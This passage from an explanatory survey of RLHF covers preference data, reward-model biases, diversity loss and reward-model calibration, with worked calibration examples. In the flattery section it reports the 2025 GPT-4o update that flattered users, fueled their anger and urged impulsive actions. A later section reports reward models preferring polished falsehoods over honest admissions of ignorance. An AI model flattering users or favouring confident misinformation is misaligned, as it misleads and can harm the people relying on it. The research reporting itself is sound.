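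Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose an assistant's side of conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the responses of the researchers' 52-billion-parameter assistant to the writers' responses about 57% of the time. The researchers urge caution about this result, and the crowdworkers did little fact-checking.

A controlled experiment by Bai and colleagues provides firmer evidence that fresh data helps. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models, and another on the same number of comparisons, about two-thirds of which involved responses from improved models, including some already trained on preferences. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant.

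Making an assistant helpful could conflict with making it harmless. Reward models trained only on comparisons about one quality did much worse than random guessing at judging the other. Assistants trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful replies.

Preference training can also damage other abilities, an effect called an alignment tax. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French. Mixing in updates from ordinary next-token training greatly reduced these declines without making labelers like the model less. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, small models got worse on standard benchmarks, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on nearly all of them.

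### Stories and other open-ended writing

Recent evidence on creative writing relies heavily on LLM judges. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after each stage of training. According to GPT-4.1-mini, two fully trained versions wrote better stories than the pretrained model more than 97% of the time.

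This result can't all be credited to preference training, because both versions also went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The pretrained model was also easy to beat, since it had not learned to follow instructions. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards won only about half of their comparisons, which suggests that better storytelling requires training aimed at it.

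Many reward models are poor judges of stories. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,133 sets of four stories, in which votes by language models and checks by people had identified one story as the best. Guessing would find the best story 25% of the time. Several reward models did worse, the lowest scoring 14.9%, which suggests they were rewarding the wrong qualities and not just making random errors. The best existing model was GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, which scored 66.3%. That score may be somewhat inflated, since other language models supplied most of the initial votes.

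Existing reward models also tended to favor stories by language models over stories by people. Xia and colleagues trained their own on about 100,000 pairs of stories, many of them based on human writing, and it scored 75.0%. In best-of-n selection, it generally chose stories closer to human preferences than other reward models did. This is promising, but a policy trained on the same reward would exploit its flaws more than best-of-n does.

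*Beyond Correctness* (2025) also found problems with reward models, using 1,800 human-labeled pairs of creative texts that were matched for length and had no factual or grammatical errors. Models that only output a score failed systematically, while generative ones that reasoned before judging had 30% higher accuracy. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a storytelling model using a generative reward model that assesses qualities such as coherence and originality. But since language models are still unreliable judges of fiction, Olmo 3's 97% win rate is weak evidence that human readers would like its stories.

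### Longer answers

Preference-trained models often write longer text than the models they start from. For the beach post, the poster's summary has 21 words, the supervised model's has 25 and the preference-trained model's has 28. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that adjusting for length lowered their models' win rate against the posters' summaries by about five percentage points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

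The effect might have been larger without limits on length. The researchers kept only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens and asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Chat models usually have no such limit, and responses grew longer in Lanchantin and colleagues' online training.

Extra length can be useful. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries improved most in how much important information they covered, which is hard to increase without more words. Length is a drawback when the extra words don't help the reader, as when InstructGPT gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

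### Flattery

A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. The best-known case is a 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing it in ChatGPT on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

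The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are often informative but can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures for the weight of each reward.

OpenAI's usual checks before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user data over their impressions, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured approval, through thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. This made it a poor check on the new reward, which also measured approval, because a taste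 for flattery could bias both.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the sycophantic behavior clearly contradicted OpenAI's specification for its models. The company had a written rule against sycophancy but no evaluation that tracked it before release. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add such evaluations and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user tests looked good.

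### Less variety

Bai and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning typically gives models a much narrower range of outputs. To measure when this happens, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from summaries to mathematics, and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows how each training stage changed this diversity, as a percentage of the pretrained model's.

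| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Only the DPO stage uses preference pairs. It removed a substantial part of the Instruct model's diversity but little of the Think model's. The Think model had already lost most of its diversity during training on the output of just two other models. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct model's training started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, but it suggests that the training data matters as much as the method.

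Stories became much less varied. The pretrained model's 16 stories were equivalent to about 6.9 completely different ones, but those from the fully trained models were equivalent to only about 2.6. The Think model's wording became more varied at the same time, so its stories could be worded differently and still have similar content.

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on simple Python problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. Most of the loss on the instruction test was therefore in the variety of good responses.

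Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also cites work that traced a stock story pattern, with a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage that reduces diversity most differs between model families. It also finds that a model's outputs can be more varied than the texts it is supposed to match, so a loss of diversity isn't inevitable.

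### Do labelers favor familiar text?

Preferences themselves may be part of the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so labelers tend to choose the more typical of two equally good responses. Leaving out noise, they write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the response's actual quality, and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's log probability is a proxy for familiarity, because a pretrained model assigns high probability to typical text.

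The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability by e^(r/β). With this reward, e^(r/β) equals e^(r_true/β) × π_ref^(α/β), so the two powers of π_ref combine:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(x, y)/β)

If the reference model generates one of two equally funny coffee jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%, the optimal policy with no bias does the same. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 69%. If α is five times β, it rises to 92%. Predicting labelers' choices more accurately wouldn't prevent this, because a perfectly calibrated reward model would reproduce their preference for familiar text.

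The researchers tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another.

These results support the theory but don't prove it, since the more typical response may also have been clearer. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much diversity the bias removes in practice.

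Labelers' taste also can't directly explain the diversity lost during supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use comparisons. That stage caused most of the loss in Olmo 3's Think version. Labelers' taste may matter more for models that lose diversity mainly during DPO or another preference-based stage.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, in which the user asks, for example, for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, the average rose from 1.83 to 3.01. But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers at once without them, or somewhat worse.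 These results cast doubt on the value of asking for probabilities, but not on the explanation of why diversity falls.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at generation time can't solve the problem, because the narrowing is in the model's weights. This seems to conflict with *Verbalized Sampling*, whose prompts recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't test asking the model for several answers in one response. They tested whether turning off its reasoning would help.

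*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests how both findings can be true. When researchers asked instruction-tuned models to choose among options with equal probability, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some prompts, the model gave one option over a million times the probability of another, a gap far too large to overcome by making sampling more random. A model may therefore be able to list many jokes about coffee, yet tell the same one to almost everyone who asks for a single joke.

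## What calibration of a reward model means, and which errors reach the trained model

A reward model can cause padding or flattery by scoring the wrong response higher. It can also score the right response higher by the wrong amount, and calibration is about those amounts. A score difference of about 1.4 implies an 80% chance that a person prefers the higher-scored response. If the reward model is calibrated, people chose the higher-scored response in about 80% of the pairs with that difference. The same has to hold for every other percentage.

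*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, writes the condition as

P(A preferred to B, given that the predicted probability is p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A reward model's calibration depends on which pairs of responses and which people the test includes. The model may be calibrated on the responses in its dataset but not on the new ones a policy writes during training.

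A calibrated reward model can predict 60% either because readers are split 60 to 40, or because nearly all of them agree but the model had too little training data to identify the response they prefer. The models in *RewardUQ* give each score an interval, which is meant to distinguish these cases. If the two summaries of the beach post score 1.4 ± 0.3 and 0.4 ± 0.2, the difference is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the predicted preference is between 62% and 82%. Such bounds pass the test if the observed frequencies stay inside them, so very wide bounds pass easily.

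Calibration on pairs also doesn't guarantee calibration on larger choices, such as picking the best of four responses. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that in general neither implies the other. For example, suppose that two of three summaries are near-duplicates, and readers are evenly split between their style and the very different style of the other summary. Every pair is then a 50–50 choice, so equal scores for all three are calibrated on pairs. But equal scores also imply that each summary is the favorite of a third of readers, when half of readers would pick the different one.

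### Measuring calibration on ten pairs

The table shows ten made-up pairs. The outcome is 1 if the labeler chose the response with the higher score and 0 otherwise.

| Pair | Score difference | Predicted probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
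| 6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width. In each bin b they compare the average prediction p_b with the observed frequency f_b, and weight the gap by the bin's share of the N predictions:

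ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

Labelers chose the higher-scored response in 80% of the pairs where the reward model predicted 90%, and in 60% of the pairs where it predicted 60%. Each group contains half the pairs, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each prediction pᵢ and its outcome oᵢ:

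Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The last column of the table adds up to 2.05, so the Brier score is 0.205.

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the confident pairs is below the diagonal, because the average prediction is 90% and the observed frequency is 80%. Overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal, because the observed frequencies are less extreme than the predictions, while underconfidence makes the curve S-shaped.

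Preference datasets store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response, and the chosen response is always the winner. If a researcher compared the predicted probability for the chosen response with how often it won, every prediction above 50% would count as correct, as Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) explain in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They instead enter each pair twice, once in each order, with a label of 1 in one order and 0 in the other. This gives the same ECE as using the probability of the higher-scored response, as the table does, but the reliability diagram covers the whole range from 0% to 100%. The diagram is also symmetric, because a 90% prediction for A over B is a 10% prediction for B over A.

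Ten pairs are far too few to test calibration. With five pairs in a bin, the observed frequency can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of at least 10 percentage points in the 90% bin. Larger samples reduce this problem, but ECE still depends on how researchers choose the bins.

### Why a low ECE can mislead

A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts a 50% chance that the first response in any pair is preferred. If each pair appears in both orders, the first response is preferred exactly half the time, so the model's ECE is 0 even though its scores are useless. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to decide which reward is better.

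This useless model has a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.205 in the example. The next table compares several ways of making predictions for the same ten pairs. It also includes the log loss, which developers minimize when they train a reward model.

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (90% and 60%) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.61 |
| All scores doubled (99% and 69%) | 0.14 | 0.222 | 0.79 |
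| Always 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| Always 70% for the higher-scored response | 0 | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| Corrected (80% and 60%) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.59 |

All of these models except the one that always predicts 50% rank every pair the same way and get seven of the ten right, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. After doubling, the log loss is worse than for always predicting 50%, because log loss heavily penalizes the near-certain mistake on pair 5.

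With the pairs in both orders, the Brier score splits into parts that show where it comes from:

0.205 = 0.25 − 0.05 + 0.005

The 0.25 is the score for always predicting 50%. The model lowers that by 0.05 by separating clear pairs from close ones, and raises it by 0.005 because its 90% predictions should have been 80%. ECE measures only the miscalibration that adds the 0.005.

The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper scoring rules. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, defines these as losses whose expected value is lowest only when the reported probability equals the forecaster's actual belief. For the Brier score this takes one line. If a share q of people prefer A and the model predicts p, the expected squared error is

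q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right comes from disagreement among readers, and no reward model can remove it. The second term is zero only if p equals q. If 73% of people prefer the better summary of the beach post, a perfect prediction still has an expected Brier score of 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Brier scores from two datasets are hard to compare because one group of labelers may disagree more than the other.

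The standard training loss is strictly proper, so ordinary reward-model training favors calibrated probabilities, but changing the loss can undo this. Suppose a developer counts every vote for the safer response twice to emphasize safety. If 60% of labelers choose the safer response, the best prediction under the weighted loss is (2 × 0.6) / (2 × 0.6 + 0.4), or 75%. The developer may want this extra caution, but 75% overstates how often labelers will choose the safer response.

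Shen and colleagues showed that ECE can improve while the data gets worse. They trained reward models on public preference datasets after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. On the UltraFeedback dataset, swapping 30% of the labels lowered the ECE from 0.183 to 0.086. The reward models kept 93% to 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on which language model they started from.

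The noise probably improved calibration by reducing overconfidence. If everybody prefers A to B, the ideal score difference is infinite, but flipping 30% of the labels reduces it to log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The researchers observed that predictions moved toward 50%. This improved calibration without adding information to the labels. A comparison of Brier scores would have shown whether the better calibration made up for the lost accuracy.

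ECE can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a reward model predicts 80% for the better response on every prompt, but 95% of readers agree with it on requests for advice and only 65% on requests for poems. If the two kinds of request are equally common, 80% of readers agree overall and the ECE is 0. But the score differences are less than half as large as they should be for advice and more than twice as large as they should be for poems. Researchers have to measure calibration separately for each kind of prompt to find such errors. These errors also matter for training, because adjusting β can't correct them.

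### Other things that papers call reward calibration

Thies and colleagues note that RLHF researchers use the word "calibration" in several senses. A method that improves calibration in one sense may leave it unchanged or make it worse in another.

Calibrating a reward sometimes means removing a bias, such as a preference for long answers. This can conflict with predicting people's choices. If 65% of labelers pick the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model calibrated to their choices predicts 65% for the longer one. After a correction for length, it predicts 50%, which may be a better training signal but is a worse forecast of what labelers choose.

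Other methods put scores for different prompts on a common scale, because Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would make the offsets meaningful. They also argue that these labels should be more reliable, since two responses tend to differ more in quality when their prompts differ. It is less clear what annotators would mean by preferring a summary of one post to a poem about something else.

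*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the "calibrated reward" of a response as the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that it beats, with ties counting as half. If the reference model writes the two summaries of the beach post equally often, the better one gets 0.75 and the worse one 0.25. These values stay the same whether 51% or 99% of readers prefer the better summary, because they depend on the order of the scores and not on the gaps between them. The method makes rewards comparable across prompts but discards how strong the preferences are.

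Balashankar and colleagues used a reward model to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from a straight line, by varying amounts, and they called the reward model miscalibrated. But a reward model that perfectly predicted people's choices could also fail this test. If 99 of the responses were almost equally good and one was terrible, accurate scores for the 99 would be close together, while their ranks would be evenly spaced.

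A reward can also be calibrated to correctness. Agnihotri and Kapoor want about 80% of the answers with a reward of 0.8 to be correct. This standard applies to each answer on its own, so a model that predicts well which of two answers is preferred may still not meet it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra step to convert Bradley–Terry scores into probabilities before using them for decisions such as blocking unsafe responses.

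The DPO loss does not determine the levels of the implicit rewards, and calibration can mean matching those levels to a true reward. It can also refer to the confidence that the trained model expresses to users.

From here on, "calibration" refers to predictions about which response people prefer, unless stated otherwise.

### Does only the ranking matter?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model has to rank responses correctly but doesn't need calibrated probabilities. They compare it to an image classifier, which is useful despite being overconfident because its users mostly care about the top answer. They say that stretching a reward model's scores without changing their order would alter the predicted probabilities but not the result of optimization.

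This is true of best-of-n, which seems to be the paper's main focus, and of a policy that maximizes the score without any penalty, but not of the KL-penalized objective. Under that objective with β = 1, doubling all the scores raises the better summary's probability from 73% to 88%.

A related result by Balashankar and colleagues also complicates the case for calibration. They show that if the goal is to beat the reference model as often as possible, according to the reward model's ranking and under the usual KL penalty, the best reward is the response's rank among the reference model's responses, not its Bradley–Terry score. For the two summaries, training on the ranks with β = 1 stops at 62%, as IPO does when all labelers agree. So a calibrated score is the right input only if developers want the policy to move further when people's preferences are stronger. That seems a sensible aim for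 most writing, since a very weak preference is little reason to accept a large change in behavior.

### Scale errors

If every score is too large by the same factor, developers can correct the error by multiplying β by that factor. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the KL penalty by the same number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the example, doubling β to 2 brings the better summary back from 88% to 73%. Developers who choose β by trying several values and reading the results will correct such an error without knowing it exists, but those who copy β from another project won't.

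This argument applies to the optimum, but training usually stops before reaching it. Agnihotri and Kapoor, for instance, trained for 100 steps with β = 0.001. With such a small penalty, the number of steps probably limits the policy's movement more than β does. Larger score differences then matter mainly because they produce larger updates.

Scale errors that vary between prompts are harder to fix. In the example with advice and poems, the reward model gives the better response the same lead, about 1.4, on both kinds of prompt. If the reference model writes the two responses equally often, a policy trained with β = 1 writes the better one 80% of the time on both. Matching readers' choices would require 95% for advice and 65% for poems. Lowering β to 0.47 gives 95% for both, and raising it to 2.2 gives 65% for both. No single β matches readers' choices on both kinds of prompt, because the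 reward model's lead is the same on both.

Developers could in principle set a different β for each prompt. For a related objective, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimal policy one prompt at a time, without requiring rewards to have the same range on every prompt. But to choose the right β for a prompt, developers would need to know how wrong the reward scale is on that prompt, and if they knew that, they could correct the scores directly.

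Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking. DPO also avoids it when the training labels come from the reward model's ranking, as in iterative DPO, because each label records only which response scored higher. The size of the gap matters if developers draw the labels at random according to the reward model's probabilities, or use those probabilities as targets, as DP3O does. Doubling the scores would then raise a target of 73% to 88%.

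Using only the ranking has a price, since DPO then treats a near-tie as being as certain as an obvious choice.

GRPO removes differences of scale by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with groups of two, the higher-scoring response always gets +1 and the other gets −1, unless they tie.

The paper also derives the policy at which this training settles, which has a different form from the usual optimum. If p is the probability of the better summary, the starting probability is 50% and groups have two responses, the condition works out to

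p × [1 − (1 − p)/β] = 0.5

With β = 1 this becomes p² = 0.5, so the policy writes the better summary about 71% of the time. The score difference doesn't appear in the equation, so the rate is the same whether 51% or 99% of readers prefer that summary. With calibrated scores and β = 1, the usual objective would have led the policy to write it 51% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

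*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows how much the division can inflate a negligible difference. The researchers trained language-model agents with GRPO and added a small bonus for accurate predictions to the main reward. When every attempt in a group failed, the main reward was identical across the group and only the bonus varied. The division then canceled the bonus's small weight, so differences in the bonus alone produced full-sized advantages. The largest possible advantage was 1.5 when the calculation pooled 4 samples and about 14 when it pooled 200. A reward model's scores for nearly identical summaries could cause the same problem, since the tiny gaps between them may be mostly noise.

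Without this division, the scores keep their scale. Agnihotri and Kapoor chose this version in order to use a calibrated reward on its own scale. The choice is good only if that scale is right. If it is wrong, the errors that differ between prompts also remain.

Scores can also be stretched unevenly within a single prompt. Suppose three equally likely responses should score 0, 1 and 2, but the reward model gives them 0, 1 and 10. The ranking is still right. With β = 1, the optimal policy under the right scores writes them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, but under the distorted scores it writes the best one almost always. Raising β to 5 restores the ratio between the best and the worst but leaves the middle one at 13%. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix the distortion either. With the right scores, GRPO's advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so training doesn't push the middle response's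 probability up or down. With the distorted scores, they are −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41, so training pushes it down.

The table shows what each error does to the trained model, or to the response that best-of-n selects.

| Method | All scores doubled | Scores doubled on some prompts only | Uneven gaps within a prompt, right ranking | Worse response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, RLOO, or GRPO without division | Same as halving β | Harmful, and no single β corrects it | Harmful, and no single β corrects it | Harmful |
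| GRPO with division | No effect | No effect | Harmful with groups of three or more | Harmful |
| DPO on labels from the reward model's ranking | No effect | No effect | No effect | Harmful |
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect | Harmful |

Offsets between prompts otherwise cancel out, but *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) explains that they can matter if developers apply a nonlinear function to the scores. For example, taking the logarithm of σ(score) turns scores of 1.4 and 0.4 into −0.22 and −0.51. If the same two summaries had scored 101.4 and 100.4, both results would be practically zero, leaving almost no difference between them. The paper therefore subtracts the score of a reference response before applying the function.

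### Ranking errors

If the reward model scores the worse summary 1.0 higher than the better one, every method makes the worse one more common. With β = 1, the KL-penalized objective lowers the better summary's probability from 50% to 27%. GRPO with division and groups of two lowers it to 29%, and best-of-4 returns the better summary 6% of the time.

Calibration can limit this damage under the KL-penalized objective. A calibrated reward model is often wrong about close pairs, but it gives them similar scores. Suppose the worse summary leads by only 0.1. The optimal policy with β = 1 still writes the better one 48% of the time, so the mistake has little effect. If an overconfident reward model gave the worse summary a lead of 3, that figure would fall to 5%. Calibration doesn't give the same protection under best-of-4 or GRPO, because neither method uses the size of the lead. Even with a lead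 of 0.1, best-of-4 returns the better summary only 6% of the time, and GRPO lowers its probability to 29%.

A small β weakens the protection too. With β = 0.1, a mistaken lead of 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 1.0 with β = 1, and the better summary's share falls to 27%. Gans argues similarly that RLHF in general can amplify the errors of a reward that is misaligned with true quality. Developers tend to choose a small β when they want a large improvement from training, so calibration may protect them least in those cases.

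Scale errors can also become ranking errors when developers add several rewards together. Suppose response A leads by 1.0 on helpfulness and response B leads by 0.6 on safety. The total favors A by 0.4. If the safety model's scores were twice as large, the total would favor B by 0.2, even though each reward model would still rank the responses the same way. Dividing the total by the group's standard deviation afterward doesn't correct the ranking. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO's ordering of responses can change in this way, with or without the division, and proposes normalizing each reward separately before adding them. Best-of-n has the same problem because it picks the response with the highest total.

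## How well calibrated reward models are, before and during training

Researchers have mostly measured the calibration of reward models on responses like those in the models' training data, where results range from very good to poor. Fine-tuning moves the policy toward responses that are rare or absent in that data.

### On familiar responses

Bai and colleagues held back 35% of their comparisons to test calibration. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the higher-scored response a little more often than the model predicted. If that error is similar on all prompts, it has the same effect as a slightly larger β.

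These results apply only to fairly clear preferences, because the dataset leaves out near-ties. If it had included them, crowdworkers would probably have chosen the higher-scored response less often, and the same scores might have looked overconfident.

Bai and colleagues also write that their reward models become less calibrated at higher scores, but the test they describe measures how accurately the models rank responses. When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. A perfectly calibrated model would show the same pattern, because two excellent responses usually have similar scores. If the typical difference in score shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, such a model's expected accuracy falls from 73% to 60%.

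A few confident mistakes are more worrying. The researchers tested their reward models on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best model ranked 86% of the pairs correctly, but three of the errors came with high confidence. In each, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one gave a polished but misleading explanation. In the most extreme case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One response apologized for not knowing and suggested Google. The other explained the Electoral College at length but said there were 270 electors (there are 538) and that 250 were needed to win (it takes 270). The reward model scored the second response much higher.

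These three errors all favored a confident falsehood over an honest "I don't know", which suggests that the model misranked such pairs and was badly overconfident about them. Three unrelated errors would be no cause for concern, since a calibrated model that predicts 95% is wrong one time in 20. Good average calibration can hide overconfidence about one kind of pair. Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model failed because people had written these responses, while its training data contained only text by language models.

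### On unfamiliar prompts and responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, studied how unfamiliar text affects calibration. They tested a small public reward model, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, on Stiennon and colleagues' summarization data. To make the text less familiar, they translated the posts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German.

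| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt both ranking and calibration much more than unfamiliar prompts did. Even on ordinary English data, the calibration error was 14.5%, so the good calibration that Bai and colleagues found doesn't hold for reward models in general.

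In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random and varied how many they changed. With a few changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original text. Such calibration is useless, like that of a model that always predicts 50%. They also doubt that the original labels still apply to the altered text.

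Preference training is more likely to cause the first problem, because the policy's new responses are still fluent and resemble the old ones, so the reward model may stay confident while its accuracy falls. Random word changes only crudely imitate how responses change during training, as LeVine and colleagues acknowledge.

Completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected. The reward model may therefore have scored the summaries with little reference to the post. Such a model could be well calibrated on average and still miss an invented fact.

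LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the reward model's raw scores. On a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%, their method scored 73% for translated summaries and 63% for translated posts, which is too unreliable for deciding when to trust a reward.

### Lower calibration error and better ranking

Calibration error can fall while ranking gets worse. This happened when Shen and colleagues swapped 30% of the training labels in UltraFeedback, though ranking got only slightly worse. With the same share of labels swapped in Anthropic's data, a reward model based on Llama-2-7B kept only 79% of its peak accuracy. A peak of 70%, for example, would have dropped to about 55%, close to guessing. Predictions also moved toward 50% faster on Anthropic's data than on most of the other datasets, and the researchers suspect its labels were noisier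 to begin with.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each grade from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a grade drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. If A has an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 4, and B is certain to get a 6, A wins 80% of the time. A's two peaks can represent readers who love it and readers who don't, which a single score can't do.

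The researchers then added quality labels and trained the model to put its probability on grades 7–9 for responses labelled good, 4–6 for normal and 1–3 for bad. On the RewardBench benchmark, Qwen-2.5-32B had an ECE of 26.7% without this training, 10.6% with the grade distributions, and 5.2% with the quality labels as well.

These figures don't show that the method beats ordinary reward modeling on calibration. The 26.7% belongs to a general language model, not to one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers also trained a Bradley–Terry version, but they report only its accuracies, which were 1.1 to 2.1 points lower. They computed the ECE on the categories good, normal and bad, so it measures whether the model predicts a response's category, not how often people prefer one response to another. Adding the quality labels brought the last improvement in calibration on RewardBench,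 but it lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's main score on that benchmark, which measures ranking, from 91.3 to 88.9.

Thies and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to compare calibration with accuracy across many reward models. For each question, they converted a model's scores for four responses into the probability that each response was the best. They excluded questions with several equally good answers. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, and this correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that because one small slip can ruin an otherwise good answer to a mathematics problem, a reward model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

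Some of this correlation between accuracy and calibration is automatic. If a reward model always gives its top response a probability near 100%, its calibration error depends only on how often that response is wrong, so a more accurate model will also look better calibrated. Dividing all of its scores by a constant could reduce the error without changing any rankings. It would be fairer to compare models after rescaling each one's scores to fit held-out data.

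### Where people disagree

Calibration matters most on prompts that divide readers, because a single label doesn't show how many prefer each reply. If a prompt asks for advice and 60% of readers prefer a blunt reply while 40% prefer a gentle one, a judge that always picks the blunt reply agrees with the majority every time, but its picks don't show that the choice is close.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained LLM judges to state the share of people who would prefer each response. They compared two ways of spending the same labeling budget. One used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and trained the judge to write the observed share. The other used 50,000 prompts with one label each and reinforcement learning. If the judge states probability p and the label is y (0 or 1), its reward is

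1 − (p − y)²

Like the Brier score, this favors stating the true share, even though the judge gets only one label per prompt. The second method worked better. The table compares it with each judge's original probabilities and with temperature scaling, which divides the judge's raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out data.

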